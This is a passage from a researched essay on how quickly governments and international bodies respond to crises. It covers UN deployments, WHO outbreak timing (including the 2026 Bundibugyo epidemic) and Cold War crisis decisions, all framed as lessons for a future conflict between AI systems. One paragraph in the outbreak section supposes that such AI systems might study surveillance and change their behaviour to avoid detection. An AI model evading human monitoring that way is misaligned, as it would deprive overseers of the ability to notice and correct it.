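If anything, the deployment figures make deployment look faster than it was. Governments' promises of troops are confidential, so Lundgren and colleagues could count only troops that eventually arrived. They also excluded the few units that took more than three years.

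These medians do not show that the UN is about as fast as the African Union, because the studies measure different intervals. Hardt measures the time from a request to the start of an operation, while Lundgren and colleagues measure the time from a mandate until each unit deploys. *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* notes that researchers still lack good tools for comparing the speed of these organisations.

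### Lack of will or slow procedure

Much of the evidence suggests that international organisations are slow because their members don't want to act. Under the same voting rules, the Security Council passed its first resolution on Kuwait in half a day and its first on Gaza in 39 days. By May 1994, 19 governments had promised to keep troops on stand-by for the UN, but Coleman and colleagues report that none agreed to send them to Rwanda. France wanted to intervene, and its troops entered Rwanda on June 23, the day after the Council approved its operation.

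Large deployments are also possible when enough governments want them. In 1960 the UN got 14,000 peacekeepers to the Congo in five weeks.

Lundgren and colleagues found that incentives affected deployment speed more consistently than military strength did. The UN pays every country the same amount per soldier, $1,428 a month at the time of their study, which is worth more to governments that spend little on their armies. Those governments sent troops faster. Countries that had taken in refugees from the war were also faster, with a 65% higher hazard of deployment. Countries with large defence budgets had an advantage only in the first months of a mission, though it should have lasted if transport and equipment were the main obstacle.

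Approval procedures may also slow deployment. Norway and Sweden are similar countries, but Norway's government can send troops abroad by itself, while Sweden's needs parliamentary approval for most present-day UN missions. Norwegian peacekeepers took four months to deploy on average, and Swedish peacekeepers took more than a year. Two countries are too few to prove that procedure causes delay, but the same pattern appears in the wider data.

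A conflict stays off the Security Council's agenda until nine members support adding it, and finding those votes in a divided Council takes time even when no member is trying to obstruct. In most of their models, Binder and Golub found that a wider spread of political views among the ten elected members lowered a conflict's hazard of reaching the agenda by about 35%. A similar spread among the permanent members mattered mainly in the early weeks.

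Coleman and colleagues add that procedure can limit what people try to achieve. After years of failed negotiations, even committed reformers came to focus only on getting a first brigade deployed. One UN official told the researchers that anyone who proposed deploying an entire mission in three months would get "laughed out of the room".

Political will probably explains most of the difference between the Council's fast and slow decisions, since the rules were the same in both. Procedure does more to explain why troops take months to arrive after the Council has agreed to send them. Both problems could slow the response to a conflict between AI systems. The leading AI developers are American and Chinese, so the United States and China would probably have a direct stake in the conflict, and either could veto a resolution as a permanent member. The Council might well meet within a day, but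 it would be unwise to count on a binding decision within a week.

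## Disease outbreaks, where each stage of response is timed

Health agencies keep better records of their own speed than cabinets or the Security Council do, mainly because outbreaks are so common. Thailand alone logged 1,435 disease events in the 18 months to June 2025, nearly three times as many as the international crises that the International Crisis Behavior Project has found in a century. Agencies also tend to write down the same few dates for each outbreak: when it began, when somebody first recorded it, when the responsible authority heard about it and when the response started. Researchers can therefore time the detection stage, which crisis datasets leave out.

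### The 7-1-7 target

Dozens of countries and institutions now measure themselves against a standard called 7-1-7, which the World Health Organization (WHO) and the non-profit Resolve to Save Lives developed. Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues (2026), in *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness*, set out its three parts:

- **Detection:** at most seven days from the emergence of an outbreak until any source first records it.
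- **Notification:** at most one day from then until the responsible health authority receives formal notice.
- **Response:** at most seven days from then until officials finish the last of seven early actions, which include investigating, confirming the disease in a laboratory, treating patients safely and informing the public.

The first two intervals roughly make up noticing time. The third covers decision time and some of implementation time. It ends later than response time as defined earlier, which ends at the first of the seven actions.

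In the largest evaluation so far, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026) assessed the Thai events. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics* covers Cambodia from January 2023 to July 2025. The table compares both with a study of five countries published in 2023.

| | Five countries | Thailand | Cambodia |
|---|---|---|---|
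| Events | 41 | 1,435 | 58 |
| Met the detection target | 54% | 85% | 62% |
| Met the notification target | 71% | 73% | 88% |
| Met the response target | 49% | 83% | 86% |
| Met all three | 27% | 50% | 48% |
| Median days to detect, notify and respond | – | 0, 0 and 2 | 6, 0 and 1 |

A country can meet each target fairly often and still miss at least one of the three in half of its events. If Thailand's delays at each stage were unrelated, about 51% of events would meet all three targets (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83), almost exactly the share that did. So Thailand doesn't seem to have one group of badly handled outbreaks whose repair would solve the problem. In the five-country study, the same calculation gives 19%, well below the actual 27%, which suggests that the same events tended to go well or badly at every stage.

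Thailand's median of zero days to detection depends on how officials date the start of an outbreak. If the disease is always present, the outbreak starts on the day cases rise above their usual level. If the disease is new to the area, it starts when the first patient falls ill. Other events start only when they meet the criteria for reporting, so an agency can detect one on day zero even if people have been ill for a while.

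Medians also hide the worst cases, such as an event in Cambodia that went undetected for 149 days. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* gives a median of six days to detection in Liberia, where 97 of 134 events met the target. Officials left out four other outbreaks because of severe laboratory delays. They had run out of supplies for one test and had to send samples abroad for another. Including those outbreaks would probably make the figures worse.

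The causes of delay are mostly mundane. In Thailand, patients sought care late and agencies coordinated poorly. None of the outbreaks in Thai hotels met all three targets. Aid workers in one camp reported a diarrhoea outbreak through the wrong channel, which delayed its detection. Officials then introduced data-sharing protocols to hear of later outbreaks sooner.

Thai law requires officials to report the most dangerous diseases within 3 hours and investigate them within 12. Officials reported 95% of events involving these diseases on time and responded on time to 99%. Legal deadlines can speed up reporting and response once an outbreak is known, but they do little to speed up detection, and officials detected only 71% of these events within a week, a lower share than for outbreaks in general.

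### One virus in two countries

In May 2026, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) both declared outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no licensed vaccine or specific treatment. Uganda met all three targets. According to Kayiwa and colleagues, the first infected traveller crossed the border on May 8, and a community leader alerted the head of the health services on May 14. The health ministry appointed an incident commander within three hours of the first laboratory confirmation, and officials had completed all seven early actions by May 16.

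By July 8, Uganda had confirmed 20 cases, but only five of those people were infected inside the country. Uganda found no new cases after July 16, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

Uganda's response times are counted from when the virus crossed the border, which leaves out the weeks it had already been spreading in the DRC. Uganda also had some help, because its officials had heard informally about suspected cases there. The figures come from the ministry and its partners reviewing their own work, and Kayiwa and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have wanted to give a good impression.

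The DRC took much longer to notice the outbreak, though nobody knows exactly how long. *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* dates the onset of the probable first patient's symptoms to April 24. But Insurance Journal (2026) puts the first confirmed death on April 20 and quotes a WHO official who thought the virus had been circulating for "a couple months".

WHO received an alert on May 5 that four health workers had died within four days. The local laboratory could test only for the Zaire species of Ebola virus, and the result was negative. Samples had to go to the capital, Kinshasa, where scientists identified the Bundibugyo species on May 14. The symptoms can also resemble those of malaria, so doctors had little reason to suspect Ebola at first.

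The DRC had 246 suspected cases by the time officials announced the outbreak. None of the earlier Ebola outbreaks in Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) was as large when officials announced it. The count then doubled in about ten days. If the virus had already been spreading at that rate, the outbreak would also have doubled in the ten days between the alert and the announcement, although some of the later rise was probably testing catching up. By November 17, WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths.

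Speed can't explain the whole difference between the two countries. The affected part of the DRC has armed conflict, displaced people and miners who move constantly, which would have made the outbreak hard to contain even if officials had spotted it early. Still, Uganda had a handful of infected travellers to trace, while the DRC had hundreds of suspected cases before its response had properly begun.

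### How long WHO takes to declare an emergency

WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" when an event is extraordinary, threatens other countries through international spread and requires a coordinated response. The declaration's force is mostly political, and it doesn't give WHO command over governments. *Pull the Alarm* (Duck of Minerva, 2020) notes that it may embarrass a government that has been withholding information.

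The table shows how long four declarations took. The dates for the first three outbreaks come from the general historical record.

| Outbreak | Clock starts | Emergency declared | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola in West Africa | WHO publishes its first report, March 23, 2014 | August 8, 2014 | 138 |
| Ebola in the eastern DRC | The DRC declares an outbreak, August 1, 2018 | July 17, 2019 | 350 |
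| COVID-19 | WHO learns of a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan, December 31, 2019 | January 30, 2020 | 30 |
| Bundibugyo virus in the DRC and Uganda | WHO receives an alert, May 5, 2026 | May 17, 2026 | 12 |

In the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, most of the delay came after people had noticed the outbreak. The virus had probably been spreading in Guinea since December 2013, and health workers took about three months to identify it. WHO then took four and a half months to declare an emergency. The Security Council met on September 18, 41 days after the declaration, and called the epidemic a threat to international peace and security. The UN set up a special mission the next day. American troops opened their first treatment unit in Liberia in November, when new cases there were already falling.

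The 138 days measure how long WHO took to treat the outbreak as an international emergency. WHO's response began earlier, as it and Médecins Sans Frontières already had teams in Guinea in March. It therefore helps to weigh measures as well as time them, as *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* proposes.

At least six reviews examined what had gone wrong, according to Busby and colleagues. In 2015 WHO's member states agreed to create a $100 million emergency fund but refused to raise their mandatory dues to pay for it. The fund can release up to $500,000 within 24 hours of an approved request.

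WHO declared an emergency much sooner for COVID-19. Its advisory committee met on January 22 and 23, 2020, and split over whether to recommend a declaration, but agreed to recommend one a week later. Eijking points out that China's reluctance to share data on how the disease had started and spread made WHO's assessment harder. So some of those 30 days are better counted as China's delay than as WHO's.

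Governments reacted to the pandemic at different speeds. Taiwan began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on December 31, 2019, the day WHO learned of the cluster. China locked down Wuhan on January 23. Italy ordered its whole population to stay at home 39 days after WHO's declaration, France after 47 days and the United Kingdom after 53.

Those last three figures are a poor guide to how fast each government could act, because the virus did not spread in all three countries at the same time and a national lockdown was rarely the first measure. Italy found its first local cluster on February 21 and sealed off the affected towns within about two days, but took 17 days to lock down the country.

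The 2026 declaration was the fastest of the four, at twelve days. Ten of those days passed before officials announced which virus they were facing, and the Director-General declared the emergency two days later. In 2014 and 2020, the advisory committee met before the declaration, but WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) announced the emergency first and promised a committee as soon as possible. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* records that the committee met on May 19 and that recommendations followed on May 22.

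Sources differ by one day on the date of the 2026 declaration. WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), a situation report from its African office, gives the earlier date, May 16. The difference is small compared with the 138 days of 2014, but using the earlier date would halve the decision time in 2026.

The quick declaration did not bring the epidemic under control. According to Think Global Health, the African Union's health agency complained on May 28 that early pledges had shrunk from $500 million to $290 million in a week. By September, the epidemic was the second-largest Ebola outbreak in history, and that month Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues (2026) reported in *Notes from the Field* that the response in the DRC was still missing its targets for five basic tasks, including tracing contacts, testing samples and isolating patients.

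### The price of faster monitoring

In October, WHO (2026) launched a strategy under which every country should, by 2030, be able to detect new health threats within 24 hours of their appearance. Eijking argues that this kind of speed has a drawback, because it changes whose judgement counts.

In WHO's "rapid risk assessment", staff use algorithms to search news and other open sources for key words, and check what they find with health authorities, laboratories and other contacts. They then rate the overall risk as low, moderate, high or very high, and on that basis recommend dropping the matter, sending it for internal grading or referring it to the Director-General as a possible international emergency.

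Eijking sees three problems with this. Authority moves from scientists and doctors who know the disease to the people who manage the flow of data. A single rating cannot record a specialist's disagreement. And WHO picks its experts from an existing pool, so outsiders are less likely to challenge them. Eijking fears that together these changes weaken the checks on overconfident experts.

The UN's World Food Programme uses drones and a machine-learning tool that cuts the time needed to assess disaster damage from weeks to hours, but this makes the agency dependent on the companies that supply the technology.

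The argument is plausible, but it rests on the organisations' own guidance and publicity. Eijking does not test whether faster assessments are wrong more often, and explicitly leaves open whether these mechanisms work. The false negatives in the DRC show how a quick answer can mislead. Officials had a test result that seemed to rule out Ebola until a slower laboratory hundreds of miles away corrected it.

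### What carries over to other crises

Practice and fixed definitions seem to help. Across several hundred outbreaks that WHO reported between 1996 and 2014, the median delay from first symptoms to discovery was 20 days, and delays tended to shorten over the period. Kayiwa and colleagues credit Uganda's speed in 2026 partly to nearly two decades of earlier outbreaks, which had left it with trained teams, emergency stocks and an operations centre. A government could prepare similarly for other emergencies by agreeing in advance what counts as an incident, who must be told and how soon, and then rehearsing.

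But practice works best on threats that resemble earlier ones. Although the DRC was experienced and facing its 17th Ebola outbreak, its most widely available tests were designed to detect the species it had encountered most often, and they missed a different one.

*What makes an acute emergency* contrasts Ebola, which returns often enough to feel familiar, with the H1N1 influenza of 2009, where officials first had to deal with novelty and a lack of information. A conflict between AI systems would be more like H1N1, at least the first time. Officials would have no baseline of normal cases to compare it with and no laboratory test to confirm it.

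Detection times from disease outbreaks are probably optimistic for a crisis in which one party wants to stay hidden. A virus may escape a poorly matched test, but it won't study the surveillance system and change its behaviour to avoid detection. AI systems in conflict with one another might do that if they saw human attention as a threat. The closest parallel in the outbreak record is a government that withholds data, and even then patients are still in hospitals and doctors still talk about what they see.

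## Records of Cold War crisis groups: how leaders used hours and days

Historians can time a government's decisions to the hour for some Cold War crises, because secretaries took minutes, President Kennedy secretly taped many of his meetings, and archives have since released much of this material. These records show how fast a powerful government can act when its leaders drop almost everything else. Decisions to launch nuclear weapons under attack are a separate problem, because leaders would have to make them within minutes.

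### Cuba in October 1962

In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union began secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Chang and Kornbluh, 1998) gives a detailed chronology of how the American government found them and responded. All times are in Washington time.

- **October 14, early morning:** An American U-2 spy plane photographs western Cuba.
- **October 15, late afternoon:** Analysts find medium-range missiles in the pictures. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, hears that evening but waits until morning to tell the president. No briefing could be ready sooner, and he fears that a hurried night meeting would give the secret away.
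- **October 16, 8:45 a.m.:** Bundy tells Kennedy. At 11:50 a.m. Kennedy holds the first meeting of about 14 advisers, the group that became known as ExComm.
- **October 20, afternoon:** Kennedy provisionally chooses a naval blockade.
- **October 21, 10:00 a.m.:** He gives it final approval.
- **October 22, 7:00 p.m.:** He announces the missiles and the blockade on television.
- **October 24, 10:00 a.m.:** The blockade takes effect.
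- **October 28, 9:00 a.m.:** Radio Moscow broadcasts the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's agreement to remove the missiles.

Kennedy learned of the missiles two days after the plane photographed them, and about 16 hours after the analysts recognised them. But the first missiles had reached Cuba in the first half of September, so the government took at least a month to notice them. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) reports that American intelligence never detected the nuclear warheads, which were in Cuba from October 4 to December 1. The government caused some of the delay itself. The National Security Archive also reports that Bundy and Secretary of State Dean Rusk had barred U-2 flights directly over Cuba from September 10 because they feared an incident.

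The decision time, from Bundy's briefing to Kennedy's final approval, was five days and an hour. The implementation time was exactly three days. The response time, which ended with the speech, was six and a half days if counted from Bundy's briefing and more than five weeks if counted from the arrival of the first missiles. In the International Crisis Behavior data, the same response could score 5, 6, 7 or 9, depending on whether coders dated it to the provisional choice, the final approval, the speech or the start of the blockade.

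### From air strike to blockade

At the first ExComm meeting, the advisers discussed a "surgical" air strike on the missile sites alone, wider air attacks, an invasion and a blockade. They leaned towards military action, but the blockade was already an option. The following days mattered mainly because the advisers learned more about the air strike.

On October 17, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara reported that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, considered a surgical strike impractical. He said an attack would have to hit every military installation in Cuba and would eventually lead to an invasion. By October 21, the general in charge of the Tactical Air Command wanted several hundred bombing sorties and could promise to destroy only 90% of the missiles. Kennedy had already approved the blockade, and the general's briefing gave him no reason to reconsider.

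There was also a moral argument against a surprise attack, which Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, compared to Pearl Harbor. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, called the comparison silly, but the moral argument convinced Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon.

By the evening of October 18 most of the group supported a blockade, but the consensus broke down as they presented it to the president. The next day they split into teams, one for each option. Each team drafted a speech for Kennedy and worked through what might go wrong, then criticised the other teams' papers. During this exchange, supporters of the air strike began to change sides.

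Robert Kennedy (1969), in *Thirteen Days*, his memoir of the Cuban missile crisis, judged that if the group had had to decide within 24 hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks". The political scientist Graham Allison writes in the Christian Science Monitor's *Fifty years after Cuban missile crisis* (2012) that Robert Kennedy had no doubt that in the first 48 hours his brother, the president, would have chosen an air strike followed by an invasion. The Soviet commander in Cuba had about 100 tactical nuclear weapons that the president did not know about, and Allison thinks he would almost certainly have used them.

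Robert Kennedy is an imperfect witness. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces the heroic view of his role to his memoir, *Thirteen Days*, which Theodore Sorensen, his friend and the president's speechwriter, helped put together after Robert Kennedy's death. An article on the History News Network disputes that he was a dove from the start. When he warned early on that bombing would kill a lot of people, he was arguing that bombing alone was too weak a response.

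His remark about the deadline doesn't depend on his own role, though, and it fits the evidence that the group leaned towards force on October 16. But it is still a guess about something that never happened. A president with only a day to decide might have bombed Cuba, but he might also have delayed the choice or started with a diplomatic warning, which McNamara listed as an option that first evening.

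### How fast Moscow moved

The Soviet records are much thinner, but an official's notes survive from meetings of the Presidium, the small group that ran the Communist Party and the country. *Presidium Protocol 60* (Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union, 1962) covers the Presidium's first meeting of the crisis. The members met at 10 p.m. Moscow time on October 22, four hours before Kennedy spoke, because Soviet officials had learned that he would make an important announcement about Cuba.

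The Presidium expected an invasion. Khrushchev considered letting Soviet troops in Cuba use tactical nuclear weapons against an American airborne landing. Defence Minister Rodion Malinovsky suggested waiting until 1 a.m., because the order might give the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons themselves. The text of Kennedy's speech arrived at about that time and announced a blockade. By waiting about three hours, the Presidium had avoided making a nuclear decision on a mistaken assumption. The members adjourned and met again at 10 a.m. The historian Fursenko, in *Night session of the presidium of the Central Committee, 22-23 October 1962*, credits the restraint to Anastas Mikoyan, a senior member who calmed Khrushchev and discredited Malinovsky.

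At the morning session the Presidium ordered most of the ships that had not yet reached Cuba to turn back, but let a few of the nearest continue, including one carrying nuclear warheads. The Soviet government published its reply about 14 hours after receiving Kennedy's text, and the Presidium had adjourned for nine of those hours.

Chang and Kornbluh repeat an older account in which Khrushchev first ordered his captains to ignore the blockade and reversed the order only on October 24. The Presidium's notes are better evidence because they were taken during its meetings.

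The crisis ended equally quickly. Kennedy sent his settlement offer at 8:05 p.m. on October 27, and Khrushchev's acceptance was broadcast by radio 13 or 14 hours later. Khrushchev dictated it during a Presidium meeting, according to the Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962). Robert Kennedy had also secretly told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that American missiles would leave Turkey. Allison says this concession helped resolve the crisis. But the meeting notes mention Dobrynin's report only in the continuation of the meeting, after Khrushchev had agreed to dismantle the Soviet missiles, so it may have arrived too late to affect that decision.

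### Korea, Berlin and the Mayaguez

Three other American cases show a similar range of times, from hours to about a week and a half. Each interval in the table starts at the event in the first column. Intervals based on clock times from the general historical record are approximate.

| Event that starts the clock | President told | Course chosen | Course takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 photographs missiles in Cuba, October 14, 1962 | 2 days | 7 days (blockade) | 10 days |
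| North Korea invades the South, June 25, 1950 | 9 hours | 55 hours (air and naval support) | 3 days |
| The same invasion | 9 hours | 5½ days (ground troops) | 10 days (first battle) |
| East Germany closes the border in Berlin, August 13, 1961 | 17 hours | 4½ days (reinforcements) | 7 days |
| Cambodia seizes the *Mayaguez*, May 12, 1975 | 4½ hours | 45 hours (armed assault) | 66 hours (Marines control the ship) |

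**Korea.** According to Taylor, Secretary of State Dean Acheson telephoned President Truman at his home in Missouri on the evening of Saturday, June 24, Washington time. Truman flew back the next day and held his first meeting with his advisers that evening. He ordered supplies for the South Koreans and sent a survey group, according to a memorandum at the Truman Library. Defense Secretary Louis Johnson opposed sending ground troops.

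The State Department's *Korean Situation* (1950) records that the group met again at 9 p.m. on Monday and Truman ordered air and naval forces to support the South. By Friday, June 30, he had approved air strikes on North Korea, a naval blockade and the use of ground troops. Kennedy's advisers moved away from force as the Cuban crisis went on, but Truman moved towards it in Korea because the South Korean army was collapsing and each measure soon proved too weak.

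East German soldiers began laying barbed wire in Berlin just after midnight on August 13, 1961, and cut the city in two within hours. Rusk issued a statement the same day saying the closure violated the agreement under which four powers controlled Berlin. The three Western governments sent Moscow a formal protest on August 17. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, a group of senior officials agreed on August 15 that the closing was "not a shooting issue", and on August 17 Kennedy decided to send a battle group of 1,500 to 1,800 men. It reached West Berlin on August 20.

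Whether Berlin has a response time at all depends on which event counts as the crisis. The United States took four and a half days to respond to the threat to West Berlin, but it never really tried to change the course of the border closing, and none of those measures was meant to remove the barrier. The History Reader's *President Kennedy and the Berlin Wall* recounts that Kennedy had already told an aide that Khrushchev might build a wall to stop the flow of refugees, and that he could not act to keep East Berlin open.

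Forces of the new Khmer Rouge government seized the American merchant ship *Mayaguez* off the Cambodian coast. Head, Short and McFarlane report in *Mayaguez Crisis* that the National Security Council first met nine hours later. President Ford approved the idea of an armed assault at a midnight meeting on the second day. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger pressed for the earliest possible attack, partly to keep the Cambodians from moving the crew to the mainland.

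The order for air strikes went out at 5:10 p.m. on May 14, while the council was still meeting, according to an after-action report at the Ford Library. Marines took control of the ship shortly after 9 p.m. and found nobody aboard.

### What set the pace

Secrecy gave Kennedy nearly a week to decide how to respond. According to the JFK Library, he kept to his official schedule so that nobody would suspect an emergency. When he met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on October 18, Gromyko insisted that Soviet aid to Cuba was purely defensive, and Kennedy did not reveal that he knew about the missiles. The next day, the Pentagon denied a press report about them. By October 21, several newspapers had worked out most of the story, and Kennedy and McNamara persuaded three publications to hold it. The secret probably would not have lasted much longer.

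Robert Kennedy thought publicity, like a 24-hour deadline, would have led to a more dangerous choice. Truman and Ford had no such period of private deliberation, because the invasion and the seizure were soon public. A government watching a conflict between AI systems might also lack one if those systems could read its messages.

Existing plans shortened the time needed to carry out a decision. On October 1, two weeks before the decisive photographs, McNamara told the admiral commanding American forces in the Atlantic to be ready for a blockade of Cuba. The air force had already set October 20 as its deadline for being ready to bomb the island. Kennedy therefore had two options the armed forces could carry out quickly. The force sent to recover the *Mayaguez* was less well prepared. NDU Press (2016) lists "forces not tailored to the mission" among the operation's difficulties, along with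 limited intelligence and a short timeline.

The leaders also saved time by consulting few people until they had made up their minds. Kennedy briefed congressional leaders at 5 p.m. on October 22, two hours before his speech. Some senators argued for an air strike or invasion instead, but it was too late to change the decision. Britain and France also learned of it that day. Truman told congressional leaders on June 27, 1950, that he was about to announce air and naval support for South Korea. He released the statement before the Security Council voted to recommend such help. The drawback of deciding this way is that Congress and allied governments can only endorse or reject a decision they had no part in.

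Consulting just one ally could take days. On October 24, 1962, the State Department asked its ambassadors to NATO and Turkey how the Turks would react if the United States gave up its missiles in their country. One answer arrived after 31 hours and the other after 50. When the question became urgent on October 27, Kennedy and six advisers quickly approved the secret assurance about the missiles without telling the Turks or the rest of ExComm.

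Slow messages caused other delays. On October 26, Khrushchev sent a private letter offering a settlement, and its last section reached Washington about 12 hours after the letter was delivered to the American embassy in Moscow. The next day he sent a second letter that added a demand about Turkey. *Presidium Protocol 62* (Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union, 1962) records the decision to broadcast the second letter on the radio, and the White House had the full text within about two hours of the broadcast's start. Kennedy gave his own reply to the press to avoid a delay like that of the first letter.

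Kennedy's advisers could decide within minutes, but information from the navy also reached them slowly. On the morning of October 24, ExComm discussed how to intercept ships that had already turned back, because reports from surveillance planes took hours to reach the White House, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. The Presidium had decided to recall most of its ships more than a day earlier.

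### When more time helped

The events of October 27 support the lesson people often draw from the Cuban missile crisis, that leaders make better decisions when they have more time. Four days earlier, ExComm had agreed that if Cuban forces shot down a U-2, American aircraft would destroy the missile site responsible. On the 27th, a Soviet missile shot one down and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Robert Kennedy recalled "almost unanimous agreement" to attack the next morning, but the president refused.

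Soviet officers in Cuba carried out the attack on their own, and Malinovsky later reprimanded them. ExComm assumed that the Kremlin had ordered it and meant to escalate the crisis. Following the existing plan would have been faster but would have meant retaliating against Moscow for something it had not ordered.

Haste may also have led to deaths in the *Mayaguez* operation. On May 13, CIA director William Colby told the National Security Council that the ship was anchored near the island of Koh Tang, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting*. Marines landed there to rescue the crew, who were elsewhere. By the time other Marines boarded the ship, the Cambodians had put the crew on a fishing boat to send them back. Forty-one Americans died in the effort to recover about 40 people; 23 of the dead were killed in a helicopter crash during the preparations.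 If Ford had waited a few more hours, the crew might have come home without a landing, but he could not have known that, and the threat of force may have helped to free them.

Delay in carrying out orders seems to have helped the crew. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and his staff refused to issue orders to fire on all Cambodian patrol vessels because they feared the crew might be on one of them. The Department of War cites a researcher who credits Schlesinger's resistance with saving the crew. Ford saw the resistance as insubordination and later fired Schlesinger.

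The Korean War is the strongest counterexample. By early August 1950 the North Koreans had driven the American and South Korean armies into a small area around the port of Pusan. If Truman had spent two weeks weighing ground troops as carefully as ExComm weighed the blockade, the troops might have had nowhere to land.

Waiting was risky in Cuba as well. On October 16, analysts thought none of the missiles was ready to fire. By October 20, they estimated that the Soviets could fire missiles from 16 launchers within eight hours of an order, and by October 28 they considered all 24 launchers fully operational. An air strike therefore became more dangerous while the advisers debated it. The blockade left the missiles already on the island in place, and on October 26 Kennedy told ExComm that he did not expect it to get them removed.

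The days after the speech were also more dangerous than the days before it, because both sides were on alert and each day brought new chances for an accident. On October 27 alone, Cuban gunners hit an American reconnaissance aircraft, Soviet officers shot down Anderson's plane, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace through a navigational error. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the American fighters sent to help it apparently carried nuclear missiles. Kennedy's first six days gave his advisers time to find the flaws in their plans. More days of public confrontation would have given them more time to think, but would also have brought more incidents like these.

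In Berlin, a faster response might have reassured West Berliners sooner. It might also have stopped the East Germans while the barrier was only wire, but Western leaders were not willing to risk a war, so their slowness did not deprive them of an option they wanted to use.

### A small and famous sample

Four crises are far too few to show that an extra day makes a good decision more likely. Laboratory experiments can change the deadline and keep everything else the same, but nobody can rerun October 1962 with a 24-hour deadline. The outcome can also influence how people judge the process. If the blockade had led to war, historians might now cite those six days as an example of indecision.

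Individual leaders may matter as much as the time available. The United States Institute of Peace, a research institute funded by Congress, calls the Cuban missile crisis the best-documented case of presidential decision-making in extreme danger, but argues that it shows the limits of crisis management. It adds that the outcome could have been very different under another president.

The evidence is also mostly American. There are only terse notes for the Soviet Presidium, and this section has no comparable records for the governments of North Korea, East Germany or Cambodia. Even the American records have gaps. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume XIV, Berlin Crisis, 1961-1962*, documents on the first discussions of the border closing are sparse, and two histories based on interviews disagree on some details.

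These cases are well documented because they were dramatic and their leaders gave them almost complete attention. Kennedy cancelled the rest of an election tour to deal with Cuba. Officials who handle a less alarming event alongside their normal work will probably respond more slowly. But a crisis that a government resolves in an afternoon rarely becomes famous, so the sample may leave out some of the fastest decisions.

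## Inquiries into surprise attacks: from warning to action

President Kennedy's advisers were debating air strikes within a day of analysts recognising the missiles in Cuba. Other governments have had equally good intelligence and done almost nothing until the enemy attacked. The warning lag is the time from a usable warning to action on it. It can include the end of noticing time, all of decision time and the start of implementation time. The best evidence comes from official inquiries, whose members can question the people involved and check their answers against logs, tapes and telegrams.

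Governments surprised by an attack often had intelligence that it was coming, according to the political scientist Richard Betts in *Surprise Attack* (1982). European leaders had many signals of Germany's attack in the West in 1940, and the histories of Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli wars include many missed chances to react. Leaders doubt a warning, especially if no attack followed earlier ones. They may also fear that preparing for an attack will provoke one, or delay expensive steps such as calling up reservists until they feel sure. Betts therefore thought that governments should worry less about collecting more intelligence and more about how leaders respond to it.

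### Six attacks

The table gives timings for six attacks. The dates for the attacks on Pearl Harbor, the Soviet Union and Ukraine come from the general historical record, and the others come mainly from inquiries and archives. The "last chance" is roughly the latest moment when a missed precaution could still have helped.

| Attack | First usable warning | Last chance to act | Action before the attack | Warning lag |
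|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, December 7, 1941, 7:55 a.m. | War warning to Pacific commanders, November 27 | Radar contact, 7:02 a.m. | Precautions against sabotage | At least 10 days |
| Soviet Union, June 22, 1941, before dawn | British warning in April, among many others | Evening of June 21 | Alert order, about 12:30 a.m. | About 2 months |
| Israel, October 6, 1973, 2 p.m. | King Hussein's warning in late September | Morning of October 5 | Call-up of reserves, about 9 a.m. on October 6 | About 10 days, or 5 hours from the final warning |
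| Falkland Islands, April 2, 1982 | Intelligence giving the date, early evening of March 31 | About March 9 for a fleet, March 18 for a submarine | Order to prepare a task force, evening of March 31 | A few hours |
| Ukraine, February 24, 2022, before dawn | American warning to Ukraine, early November 2021 | The last days before the attack | Call-up of reservists, February 22 | About 16 weeks |
| Southern Israel, October 7, 2023, about 6:30 a.m. | Signs in Gaza, about 9 p.m. on October 6 | The hours after 3 a.m. | A small team sent south, about 4:30 a.m. | About 7½ hours |

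The American commanders in Hawaii expected war, but most officers thought Japan would strike in Southeast Asia or the Philippines. The army commander, General Walter Short, prepared for sabotage by parking his aircraft close together, which made them easier to guard but also left them more exposed to bombing. Radar operators detected the Japanese planes about 50 minutes before the attack, but the officer they telephoned took them for American bombers due from California. General George Marshall sent a fresh warning from Washington by commercial telegraph, but it reached Short hours after the raid.

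Stalin is Betts's clearest example of a leader who feared provoking the enemy. He believed he could avert a German attack by avoiding "provocative" defences. Even the alert he approved the night before the attack told commanders not to respond to provocations, and many units received it only after the Germans had opened fire.

The Ukrainian case shows that allies can take different amounts of time to act on the same warning. The United States sent the CIA director to Moscow in early November 2021 to warn against an invasion, and later published much of its intelligence. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, worried that talk of war would cause panic and wreck the economy. Several European governments doubted that Russia would invade. Russia had massed troops near the border that spring and then withdrawn some of them, so the doubters could cite a recent false alarm.

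### The Falklands: a fast decision that came too late

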